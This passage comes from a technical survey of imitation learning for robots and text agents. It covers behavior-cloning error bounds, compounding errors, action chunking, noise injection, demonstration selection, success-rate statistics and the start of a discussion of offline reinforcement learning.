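$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

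with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Π is the set of policies that the network could represent and |Π| is its size. H doesn't appear. Where mistakes are scattered evenly over the steps, this means that ε has to shrink as tasks get longer. A 500-step task with the same 60.5% chance of a clean run has an error rate of 0.1% per step, not 1%. This is plausible because a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from.

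The result requires that Π contain the expert's policy and that the learned policy use the same parameters at every time step. If each step had a separate policy, log|Π| would grow in proportion to the horizon H, and the bound would depend on H again.

Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate expert networks of the same architecture, which ensured that the first condition held. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider. Longer horizons did not noticeably increase the shortfall for the walker, and in the game they slightly reduced it.

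On a third task, a small GPT-2 model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. This is the closest of their tests to an agent that writes text, and longer horizons did hurt performance. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. The horizon can therefore matter indirectly, since a household task with twice as many commands is usually also more complicated.

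### Does a finetuned VLM meet the conditions?

A VLM uses the same weights at every step, so it satisfies the sharing condition. Models that output text or action tokens also use the log loss. π0 uses flow matching instead of the log loss, and Kim and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA on absolute error instead.

The condition that the policy class contains the expert is much harder to satisfy. No policy that chooses from the current image alone can reproduce the choices of EMMA's planner, which has complete information about the environment. Human demonstrators also act on things the camera doesn't show. During a pause like the one at the start of Cowling's recordings, every image looks the same, so a policy without a clock or a memory can't learn when to start. Demonstrators also have habits that last through a whole recording, such as approaching a cup from the left, and a model that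 gets only the current image may switch from one person's habit to another's halfway through.

If this condition fails, the guarantee can depend on the horizon again. When even the best available policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon_{apx}$ of the recorded steps, the general guarantee for behavior cloning with a loss that counts mistakes contains a term of order $RH\varepsilon_{apx}$, which cannot be improved in general. Foster and colleagues prove a horizon-free guarantee for the log loss under a stricter condition, that the best available policy is close to the expert over whole runs. Nobody has checked whether a VLM meets this stricter condition.

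Demonstrations from many people also violate the assumption of a deterministic expert. For an expert who varies, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. The size of this term depends on

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\Big[\big(Q_h^{\pi^*}(x_h,\pi^*(x_h))-Q_h^{\pi^*}(x_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big]$$

which measures how much the expert's variation affects the result. If some people pass a cup on the left and others on the right, and both always succeed, these choices add nothing to σ². Sloppy demonstrators mixed with careful ones do add to it. For a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the task, σ² is at most 1 at any horizon, so variation between people slows learning without making long tasks worse. If every step carries its own reward, the required number of demonstrations can grow with H² again.

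The bound is also useless for predicting how many demonstrations a large model needs. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, counting every possible setting gives a log|Π| of about 78 billion, far more than the number of demonstrations in any dataset. The bound explains how performance should change with the horizon, but a study like Chand and Villa Floran's is a better guide to how many demonstrations are needed.

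Foster and colleagues show that interaction can still help. They construct a two-step problem where the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any error in it is easy to correct at the second step. The more complex the first action, the more demonstrations a model needs to learn from recordings alone. An interactive learner can skip copying that action and learn the correction from a handful of attempts. Similarly, a robot might do better by learning to straighten a bad grasp than by reproducing each demonstrator's exact way of reaching.

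### Commands in words and motions in numbers

The argument about whole runs depends on a policy being able to match the expert exactly. A household agent can do this because its commands are discrete, such as "go to cabinet 2". A phone agent chooses coordinates, but a tap anywhere inside a button has the same effect, so its actions are nearly as discrete. The results of Rajaraman and colleagues and of Foster and colleagues are therefore the relevant ones for these agents.

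A robot arm that should move by 0.5 may move by 0.4998, and it will almost never reproduce the expert's number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that counting mistakes therefore doesn't work for continuous actions. Even when a learner fits a smooth function of one variable from n noiseless samples, it can reduce the average error to about 1/n and still not match the function exactly anywhere outside the samples. Every step then counts as a mistake, which makes the count useless. Finetuned robot models nevertheless succeed in more than 97% of attempts on LIBERO's standard tasks, so most of these deviations must be harmless, and the size of an error and whether it grows are what matter for robots.

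Dividing each action dimension into 256 bins, as RT-2 and OpenVLA do, lets a model match the binned demonstration actions exactly. It also adds a rounding error of up to 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that such an error can itself compound.

Whether it does depends partly on the stability of the physical system. Take two runs of the same system with slightly different starting states x and x′ and different actions u and u′. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

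$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

In a stable system, the effect of any disturbance dies out at a steady rate. A ball at the bottom of a bowl behaves like this, but a broom balanced on a fingertip doesn't. A system is open-loop stable if disturbances die out when it is left alone or follows a fixed list of actions, and closed-loop stable if they die out while a controller keeps reacting to it.

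One would expect imitation to be safe when both hold. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it isn't. They construct a family of problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. A learner can make its average action error on the expert's states as small as some $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows. But when the learned policy acts on its own, for at least one problem in the family its error is at least of order

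$$\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\}$$

where L and M limit how sharply the policy can respond to a change in the state. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. It doubles roughly every 14 steps, until the error reaches a ceiling set by L and M.

The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that has no memory, responds smoothly to the state, and adds random noise, if any, that doesn't depend on the state. This includes behavior cloning and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward. Offline reinforcement learning also tends to overrate actions missing from the data. The theorem doesn't cover datasets that also contain failures and other behavior, and Simchowitz and colleagues list how much these help as an open question.

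### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems, each with a state made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the demonstrations that start near the resting point, x₁ is always zero, and along x₂ both the systems and their experts behave identically. The learner therefore can't determine from the demonstrations which system it is in, or what to do if x₁ moves away from zero.

For one choice of constants, a policy that copies the expert's responses to x₂ and responds to x₁ with strength a gives

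$$\text{system 1: } x_1\leftarrow(1.5+a)\,x_1\qquad\quad\text{system 2: } x_1\leftarrow(-0.875+a)\,x_1$$

A deviation shrinks only if the number in parentheses lies between −1 and 1. No value of a achieves this in both systems, because system 1 requires a to be below −0.5 and system 2 requires it to be above −0.125. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the deviation grow by 19% per step in either system, which is a factor of more than 5,000 over 50 steps. Each expert knows its own system and can remove the deviation in one step, the first with a = −1.5 and the second with a = 0.875.

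Left alone, system 1 is stable despite its own multiplier of 1.5, because x₂ pulls x₁ back. The expert's response to x₂ cancels this pull, so a learner that faithfully copies the response removes what kept the system stable. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

Half of the runs start in a different region, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate from a finite number of demonstrations. The learner's small error there causes the initial deviation of x₁ from zero.

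Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built this way. Policies learned by behavior cloning with a squared-error loss got worse at controlling it during training, even as their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Many teams use that error to decide when to stop training. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, since they don't feed the system's deviations back into it.

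The construction is artificial, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show how to get around it. In a one-dimensional version, the learner doesn't know whether its actions push the right way or the wrong way. A policy that alternates between the two guesses brings the system to rest within a few steps, because one of them is right. Diffusion Policy, whose randomness depends on the state, did better than plain behavior cloning in the simulations. But no such method helps in general if the system is unstable when left alone. For those systems, they prove a worst-case factor of $2^H$ for every policy learned from the expert's recordings alone, including policies with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions.

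They also prove that plain behavior cloning has an error that grows only in proportion to H if the expert's control is stable and the expert's recorded states are spread out in every direction at each step after the first. In the two-system example, recordings in which x₁ varied a little would have shown the learner how the expert corrects it. Very consistent demonstrations can lack this information. The π0 team observed that broad, messy pretraining data includes corrections and recoveries, which fits this result, but nobody has measured whether such data is spread widely enough to meet the theorem's condition.

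### Why action chunks can help

Executing a whole chunk of actions before looking again can help in the example above, because the policy's reactions make the errors grow, and a stable system corrects itself if it goes without those reactions for a while.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if a robot executes enough actions per chunk, its error when acting alone is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states. The constant doesn't depend on the length of the task. The theorem assumes that the real system is open-loop stable, that there is a limit on how sharply the policies' actions change with the state, and that the chunk comes from a policy that would be stable in some simulated version of the system, even an inaccurate one.

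The necessary chunk length ℓ is modest:

$$\ell>\frac{\log(\text{constant})}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

The constant depends on the system's stability and on how sharply the policy reacts. If disturbances shrink by 20% per step and the constant is 10, a chunk of 11 steps is enough. A longer chunk adds little protection and makes the robot act for longer without a new image. This fits Ide and colleagues' finding that π0.5 did much worse on moved objects when it executed 50 actions between images than when it executed 10.

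To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm hanging up a tool. The policies received the complete state and imitated a deterministic expert, so neither hidden information nor varied demonstrators could explain any benefit. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Training the model to predict longer chunks, without executing more of each one, had a smaller and less lasting effect.

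Chunking should fail when the system is not open-loop stable. In many robot arm setups, including LIBERO's, the policy commands a position for the hand and a separate fast controller steers the arm toward it, which makes the combined system stable. Chunking performed very badly on a simulated running robot without such a controller.

Later work leaves the explanation less certain. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunked policies with "delayed" ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on the state from several steps earlier. The delayed policies did about as well, although they make as many decisions as an ordinary policy. The benefit therefore can't come simply from making fewer decisions. The paper also proves that for smooth systems in general, without an assumption of stability, a policy with chunks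 of k actions can still suffer error of order

$$(k+1)^{H/k}$$

For H = 50, this is about 161,000 with chunks of ten and 51 with a single chunk of 50. Chunks and a delayed policy slow the exponential growth equally.

Goyal (2026) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* by adding a small error to an action and measuring whether its effect grew or shrank, first while the robot replayed the rest of its chunk and then while the policy replanned. Neither replaying nor replanning reliably shrank the error, and replanning rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Much of the growth came early, so measurements over a few steps can greatly overstate the long-run effect. Goyal concludes that compounding errors alone don't explain why chunking works. Zhang and colleagues' theorem still applies when its conditions hold, but a team shouldn't assume that its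 robot meets them.

None of this applies to agents that issue text commands. The effect of a wrong tap in a phone app does not fade on its own, so a phone agent has no comparable guarantee when it performs several actions without looking at the screen.

### Adding noise while recording

When a system isn't stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues change how they collect the demonstrations. They record half of them normally. In the other half, software adds a small random disturbance to each action as the machine executes it, while the expert keeps reacting to the result. Every record stores the action the expert intended, without the disturbance. They then apply standard behavior cloning to the combined data.

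The theorem assumes that the system and the policies are smooth and that the expert's control is stable, but the system needn't be stable on its own. Under these conditions, the squared error of a learned policy over T steps is at most of order

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times(\text{squared error on the combined demonstrations})$$

where σ is the size of the disturbance. The growth is linear in the length of the task and not exponential. Larger disturbances improve the bound, up to a limit set by how smooth the system is.

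Adding random noise to the actions during recording works because the policy's own errors also enter through its actions. Noise moves the system furthest in the directions where it amplifies errors most, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the policy will need them most. Errors grow slowly in directions that noise barely affects, so those directions need little data.

If the records contain the disturbed actions, the policy learns to copy the noise, and in tests on the simulated runner it failed badly. If every demonstration is noisy, the recordings drift away from the expert's normal path, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in some problems this leaves an error that no realistic amount of data removes. Once there were enough noisy demonstrations, the proportion of clean ones made little difference.

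On the simulated runner and a simulated humanoid, noise injection did about as well as DAgger and a related technique that adjusts the noise to the policy's errors, and sometimes better. Both of those methods need repeated rounds of collection, while noise injection collects all its demonstrations before training starts, so the dataset stays fixed. For these tasks, then, the problem was that clean recordings show no recoveries, and the demonstrations could include the recoveries the policy needed without anyone first watching it fail.

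The evidence comes from simulated control tasks with neural networks as experts, and Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous work. Threading a needle, for example, leaves little room for them. Contact is also a difficulty, because the theorem assumes smooth dynamics and the forces on a gripper change abruptly when it touches an object. For a household agent that acts through text, the analogous step would be to occasionally execute a wrong command and record how the expert recovers. EMMA's planner could do this easily, but the theorem doesn't apply to discrete commands, so only an experiment could show how much it helps.

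## Can a larger or better chosen set of demonstrations remove the problem?

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies in simulation, where a program can play the expert and supply unlimited fresh demonstrations. Some policies still failed, and because the demonstrations were all recorded under the conditions the policies would be used in, these failures must come from the model itself or from the states its own actions lead to.

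### An endless supply of demonstrations

The scripted experts in older simulated benchmarks are a poor substitute for human demonstrators. They often command the largest movement allowed, or vary through random noise at every step. People follow smooth, narrow paths, vary their strategy between recordings and keep to a plan once they start, even if the current image doesn't show the plan.

Park and Levine wrote expert programs with these properties for OCBench, their set of 28 simulated robot-arm tasks. For each demonstration, the program picks random points for phases such as grasping, lifting and carrying, and joins them with a smooth curve. It also varies the speed and the grasp, and occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. A single GPU can simulate 200,000 steps a second, so the researchers could replace the training data with 25,000 new episodes after every 100,000 weight updates.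 Most of their policies receive the exact positions of objects and joints instead of images, which removes perception as a source of error.

With this stream of data, a policy that outputs one action at a time almost completely failed at two simple tasks, moving a single block and moving one disk in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A policy that outputs 25 actions and spends half a second executing them all before observing again did far better. Too little data or a change in environment can't explain the first policy's failure, because the data was unlimited and the test conditions matched it.

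One hypothesis is that a policy that decides at every step has more chances to make compounding errors. To test this, the researchers trained a policy that also decides at every step but sees the state from up to nine steps earlier, with the delay chosen at random. It did well, though not as well as the policy with chunks. Like the results for the delayed policies in the previous section, this suggests that compounding errors alone can't explain the failure.

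Another hypothesis is that a single-step policy can't follow a plan it can't observe. The researchers changed the expert to replan at every step, which left no long-term plan to follow. The gap between the two policies shrank but didn't close, so both explanations may be partly right.

Policies that received the last 25 states fit the demonstrations better but did worse at the task, even though seeing the recent past should help if the hidden plan matters. They may have learned to repeat their previous action, which is usually close to the next one. A longer input can also differ from the training data in more ways, which may make errors more likely. Park and Levine don't settle which explanation is right.

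### When more data does slightly worse

The researchers also compared fixed datasets that differed only in size. They used 10,000 and 50,000 episodes for a block-moving task, and 10,000 and 30,000 for a longer task with blocks, a drawer and a window. In both tasks, the larger dataset gave a slightly lower success rate, and the difference was statistically significant over four independently drawn datasets of each size.

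Earlier reports of this effect, in self-driving cars and robotics, blamed differences in what the larger dataset contained, but here both datasets came from the same source. The researchers concluded that an undersized network wasn't the sole cause, because the effect persisted with 540 million parameters. Measuring the error in the final actions instead of the flow-matching loss didn't fully explain it either. Their remaining hypothesis, for which they have only indirect evidence, is that a policy that has memorized its data follows the nearest recorded path, which keeps it close to states the expert visited.

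This effect is small and appears at 10,000 episodes or more, so it is not a reason to collect less data for an ordinary finetuning project. Chand and Villa Floran found large gains between 25 and about 400 demonstrations. But the effect does suggest that more of the same data eventually stops helping. Park and Levine generated 100,000 episodes of a task that requires placing four blocks in fixed positions, and 65% of them succeeded. A flow-matching policy trained on the successful episodes had a success rate of 0%.

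Part of the difficulty is that the expert is hard to fit. On two OCBench tasks, success kept rising as the researchers enlarged the network to about half a billion parameters, even though the policy had perfect information about the scene and only one task to learn. Models that predict discrete tokens needed fewer parameters than flow-matching models, but they also improved with size.

### Why the loss on held-out demonstrations misleads

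Developers usually set aside some demonstrations, measure the loss on them during training and stop when it no longer falls. In Park and Levine's experiments with fixed datasets, this rule would have stopped training much too early. After the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, the success rate generally didn't drop and ended substantially higher. The opposite happened in a system that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, where control got worse while the held-out error fell.

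The held-out loss covers only states that the expert visited. Park and Levine showed why this matters by changing the scale of the policy's inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. The inputs contained the same information at every scale, and the training and held-out losses were almost identical, but the success rates differed substantially.

They then had the scripted expert make a new plan at each state a policy reached on its own, and measured the error between the policy's action and the expert's. This error predicted success better than the held-out loss did. But measuring it requires an expert who can say what to do in states that the demonstrations don't contain, so it can't be computed from a fixed dataset alone.

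Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, found that even the average success rate can hide what a policy has lost. They use a measure from language-model testing called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. If q(c) is the chance of success in one attempt from starting position c, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_c\big[1-(1-q(c))^k\big]$$

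Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time from each of two starting positions. Its pass@1 is 40%, and its pass@10 is more than 99%. After further training, it succeeds 90% of the time from the first position and never from the second. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@10 falls to 50%.

This is roughly what happened in their experiments. They trained diffusion policies on 200 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks, and finetuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of 65 household tasks. With more training, pass@1 kept improving or leveled off, while pass@k for large k peaked earlier and then often declined. The policies became more reliable from starting positions they could already handle but lost the ability to succeed from harder ones.

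Overfitting appears to be the cause. Two policies trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task at first made increasingly similar predictions on new observations, then increasingly different ones as each fitted its own set more closely. This fits Park and Levine's hypothesis about memorization. Following the nearest recorded path could help from most starting positions but still fail from those far from any recording.

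Held-out demonstrations can still be useful if developers look beyond the average error. Sun and colleagues sample many actions for each held-out observation and rank them by distance from the expert's action. The errors of the best samples indicate whether the policy can still produce a good action, and those of the worst samples indicate how reliable it is. They normalize both errors and pick the point in training where the larger one is lowest. On one simulated task, where a robot threads a needle-like object, this led to the same choice as a much more resource-intensive search using attempts at the task.

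They also tried this on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using a wrist camera and 680 training demonstrations. The method picked epoch 46 of 200, where an epoch is one pass through the data. In five attempts from each of 20 starting positions, the model from that epoch beat the final one by 10 points on pass@1 and 20 points on pass@5.

### How precise is a success rate?

Whether a 10-point lead means anything depends on the number of attempts. If n independent attempts give a success rate of p̂, the range that should contain the true rate 95% of the time is about

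$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 28 successes in 40 attempts, the success rate is 70%, with a range of 56% to 84%. With 280 successes in 400 attempts, the rate is still 70%, but the range is 65.5% to 74.5%, about a third as wide.

Comparing two policies is harder because both success rates are uncertain. The last column of the table gives the difference in measured success rate that two equally good policies would exceed only 5% of the time, assuming both succeed about 70% of the time.

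| Attempts per policy | Range around a 70% rate | Difference that chance rarely exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | 28 points |
| 40 | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 90 | ±9 points | 13 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | 6 points |

An experimenter needs about 290 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 70% to 80%. Few studies on real robots run that many. With 100 attempts per version, the 10-point lead in the block-pushing test could easily be luck. Chand and Villa Floran used 400 attempts for each figure, which is still too few to separate π0 at 49.8% from GR00T N1.7 at 52.0% on LIBERO's Long suite.

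The formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. After 40 successes in 40 attempts, it gives a range of zero width, although a policy that succeeds 91% of the time would get the same result in about one of every 40 such tests.

Running more attempts also doesn't remove the variation between training runs. On the Hanoi task with one disk, Park and Levine trained a flow-matching policy twice with different random seeds. The average success rate was 41%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, even though they ran thousands of attempts. A careful comparison therefore needs several trained models and many attempts with each.

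### Repeating a few situations or covering many

When a team can collect only 100 demonstrations on a new robot, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation*, found that it is better to start by repeating a few object placements. The usual advice is to vary the placements as much as possible. In slides for ICML 2026, they say that they first adjusted the learning rate, training time and chunk length, without consistent success.

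Their argument starts from N demonstrations spread evenly over K distinct situations. The policy's worst expected error is then at most

$$C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}+\frac{Lc}{K^{1/d}}$$

Here σ is the noise in the demonstrations, L is how quickly the right action changes between situations, d is the number of ways a situation can vary (two for a position on a table, for example), and C and c are constants. The first term is the error from having few examples of each situation, which grows with K. The second is the error from gaps between situations, which shrinks as K grows, so an intermediate K is best.

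For positions on a table, the best number of different situations, K, grows with the square root of the number of demonstrations, N. If the best K is 6 for 100 demonstrations, it is 8 or 9 for 200. With 100 demonstrations, the bound is 0.49Cσ for six situations and 1.06Cσ for 100, so using a different situation for every demonstration more than doubles it.

The derivation doesn't prove that repetition is better, because it assumes that the policy copies what it learned in the nearest recorded situation. A method that averages over several neighboring situations would also reduce the noise, without repetition, and would face the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues call their assumption idealized and acknowledge that neural networks may interpolate more smoothly between recorded situations. The case for repetition therefore depends on their experiments.

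They finetuned π0.5 for a real robot arm on four tasks: stacking a cube, placing a cup on a coaster, sweeping a block into a dustpan and putting toys in a box. The baseline used a different placement for every demonstration. Their method used six placements, called anchors, for most of the demonstrations. When the budget was 100 demonstrations, 80 of them used the anchors.

The team used the rest to find and correct placements where the policy did poorly. After training on the anchors, they recorded single demonstrations at other placements and measured how far the policy's predicted actions were from the expert's. They recorded more demonstrations near the placements with the largest errors. Then they froze the first policy and trained a small low-rank correction on the new data.

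The tests used three nested regions covering 25%, 50% and 90% of the workspace, with 20 attempts per task in each region. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Demonstrations | Baseline, all regions | Anchors, all regions | Baseline, widest region | Anchors, widest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8 | 46.3 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 31.7 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 65.0 |
| 150 | 52.9 | 83.8 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

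Each figure for all regions comes from 240 attempts, so chance can't explain gaps of 31 to 41 points. Most of the gain seems to come from the repetition. The policy still succeeded 57.1% of the time with 100 demonstrations and the same six anchors, without the search for weak spots or the separate correction. The success rate rose and then fell as the researchers increased the number of anchors to 12.

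However, success in the widest region was 55.0% when all 100 demonstrations repeated the anchor placements, compared with 65.0% when 20 of them covered other placements.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a policy trained on a thousand demonstrations of one combination of conditions did poorly. Their successful policy used ten demonstrations in each of 16 combinations, and Chen and colleagues used about 13 at each of six anchors, so both covered several situations and repeated each one. The anchor experiments varied only where the objects were, so they don't show that six situations are enough for new lighting, objects or rooms.

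### Slower demonstrations and demonstrators who have to search

The way a person performs a demonstration matters as well as where it takes place. A skilled operator who puts a cap on a pen moves quickly across the table and aligns the two parts in a brief final motion. Because behavior cloning weights every recorded step equally, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transport}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}$$

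where α is the share of steps spent on alignment. In a fluent demonstration of the pen task, α is about 10%, so 90% of the training weight goes to the part that is easy to get right.

In *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked operators to move normally until the parts were close, then slow down, make small corrections and sometimes approach slightly off-center before recovering. They recorded 100 such deliberate demonstrations for each of six real tasks, and 100 fluent ones for comparison. They also tried giving the alignment steps of the fluent recordings extra weight in training. The table gives success rates in percent, from 15 trials of each policy per task.

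| Training data | Two easy tasks | Two medium tasks | Two hard tasks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 90.0 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| Fluent, with extra weight on alignment | 90.0 | 63.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Deliberate | 93.3 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 64.4 |

The benefit was larger on the hard tasks, putting a coin into a safe and opening a lock, than on the easy ones, stacking bowls and Lego blocks. One would expect this if the model learns precision from the deliberate recordings.

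The researchers attribute most of the benefit to the variety of alignment states. A fluent recording had 22 alignment steps on average, weighted to count as 88, close to the 95 in a deliberate recording. Both therefore gave similar amounts of training on alignment, but only the deliberate recordings included off-center approaches and corrections. This fits Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem, which requires the expert's states to be spread out in every direction.

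There were too few attempts to establish this explanation. With 90 attempts per row, the 14-point gap between fluent and deliberate data is at the edge of what chance would produce, and the 8-point gap between deliberate and reweighted data could easily be due to chance. Deliberate recordings are also longer, so they take more operator time and contain more data.

Fluent recordings also contain information that an ordinary policy doesn't learn. Liu and colleagues used video from the same recordings to train the model to predict a short summary of how the scene was about to change. With fluent data alone, this raised the success rate from 50.0% to 62.2%.

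A related idea is to hide part of the task's information from the demonstrators so that they have to explore. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues tried this with robots and video games in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, and found that policies trained to copy these demonstrators generalized better. The idea also suits household agents. EMMA's planner has full information, whereas the demonstrations of a planner that had to look for the spray bottle would show how to search for it.

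### Removing demonstrations that do harm

Even successful demonstrations can make a policy worse, for example if they are sloppy or follow a strategy that is hard to copy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, identify such demonstrations by estimating how each one affects the policy's success. Their tool is the influence function, which estimates what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight, without training the model again. For a demonstration ξ, it is

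$$\text{influence}(\xi)=-\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)^{\top}\,M^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\xi)$$

Here ℓ(ξ) is the cloning loss on demonstration ξ, J is the policy's expected reward, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. Extra training on ξ moves the weights in the direction −∇ℓ(ξ), and M⁻¹ adjusts this direction for the effect of the other demonstrations. The gradient of J then gives the effect of the adjusted change on the expected reward.

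Nobody has a formula for J, because it depends on how the world responds to the robot. Agia and colleagues run the trained policy several times and score each success as +1 and each failure as −1. They estimate how much a given demonstration increased the likelihood of each action the policy took. They then multiply each estimate by the +1 or −1 for that run and add the results to get the demonstration's score. A low score means that the demonstration mostly made actions from failed runs more likely.

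On the simulated benchmark RoboMimic, policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen this way, matched the best diffusion policies. The researchers report similar gains on real robots and better results when they used the method to choose finetuning data for a general robot model. They also found that choosing demonstrations by general measures of quality sometimes gave worse data than choosing at random. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also presents the method as a way to trace a robot's failures back to particular recordings.

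CUPID works best when a dataset mixes good and bad demonstrations. It can also choose demonstrations to add, but only from those already recorded.

### Generated examples

Software can also generate additional training examples. Sun and colleagues trained a second network to generate pairs of observations and actions like those in the demonstrations, then trained policies on equal amounts of real and generated pairs. The second network can memorize the demonstrations too, so they used versions saved around the point in training when its output first became closer to its training data than to held-out demonstrations.

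On most of the simulated tasks, the generated pairs prevented the late drop in pass@10 and maintained or improved pass@1. Adding noise only to the actions also prevented the drop in pass@10, but it lowered pass@1 on some tasks, probably because some of the changed actions no longer suited the observation.

Generating images for a large robot model takes a lot of compute, so for π0.5 the researchers changed only the actions. They estimated how much the model's own actions varied at each observation and added noise of that size to the expert's action. The average action stayed the same, and the model could still succeed from difficult starting positions. But the generator learns from the original recordings, so the image-action pairs it produces mostly fill the gaps between them. If no recording shows how to pick up a dropped cup, the generator has no example to learn from.

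### Choosing data before seeing the policy fail

Two of these methods need a trained policy. Chen and colleagues train a policy on the anchors and then use its errors to decide where to record next, so their full dataset isn't fixed before training. CUPID collects no new recordings, but it needs the policy's own attempts in order to choose among the existing ones. Deliberate demonstrations and recordings with added noise don't need a trained policy, but the people who collect them have to guess which mistakes the policy will make.

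Guessing where a policy will fail is easiest when failures happen in a predictable place, such as the last few centimeters before a peg enters a hole. For example, a person can demonstrate how to correct a tilted pen cap without ever watching the policy fail. Guessing is harder on a long task, where one mistake can lead to many different situations. Few people would think to demonstrate what to do when the robot has put the third of four blocks on top of the first.

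None of these experiments tested a phone agent or a household agent that acts through text. A household simulator would make the unlimited-data test easy to run, because EMMA's planner can produce correct demonstrations for as many tasks as the simulator can generate. Training the imitator on a stream of them would show how much of its 60-point gap with EMMA comes from limited data. If the gap remained, the next step would be to have the planner also demonstrate from the states where the imitator gets stuck.

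## Can offline reinforcement learning get more from the same data?

Behavior cloning copies recorded actions whether they led to success or failure. If each record also includes a reward, a learner can tell the two apart without collecting new data. Offline reinforcement learning uses these rewards to look for a policy better than the one that produced the recordings. But a better policy has to act differently at some point, and a fixed dataset doesn't show what would happen next.

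### Joining parts of different recordings

A record for offline reinforcement learning has four parts: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Suppose a household agent has to heat a mug, and the dataset contains two recordings:

- The agent starts in the hall, goes to the counter, takes the mug and puts it in a cabinet (reward 0).
- The agent starts at the sink, goes to the counter, takes the mug and heats it (reward 1).

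Neither recording shows a successful run from the hall. Behavior cloning on both would teach the policy to copy the two final commands equally often, and cloning only the successful one would give it no example that starts in the hall.

The Q-function solves this. Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. (The recoverability measure used a version in which the expert takes over after the action.) Q-learning estimates it by repeating the update

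$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, heating the mug is worth 1 and putting it away is worth 0. Taking the mug is worth 0.9 in both recordings, because the update uses the better of the two continuations. Going from the hall to the counter is worth 0.81. A policy that always picks the action with the highest Q goes from the hall to the counter, takes the mug and heats it, though nobody recorded that run.

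In an example from Levine and colleagues, a robot with recordings of one soup made with onions and meat and another made with carrots and cucumbers could plausibly learn to make a soup with onions and carrots.

The same camera image almost never occurs twice, so a neural network has to estimate Q. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the update.

### Estimating the value of actions nobody took

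Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, since the learner has to predict the results of actions that differ from the recorded ones. Distribution shift affects these predictions both when the finished policy acts and during training. When the policy acts, it causes the same shift that underlies the H² bound for behavior cloning. During training, every state in the update comes from the dataset, but the update takes a maximum over all actions in the next state, including unrecorded ones. Training never corrects the network's estimates for those actions, so they can be badly wrong.

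Taking the maximum favors overestimates, so errors in both directions don't cancel. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. The update then passes this error to the step before, where the next maximum adds another 1.54. Without discounting, the estimates ten steps back average about 15.4, even though the true values are all 0. Real errors aren't independent, so the numbers will differ, but the estimates will still be too high.

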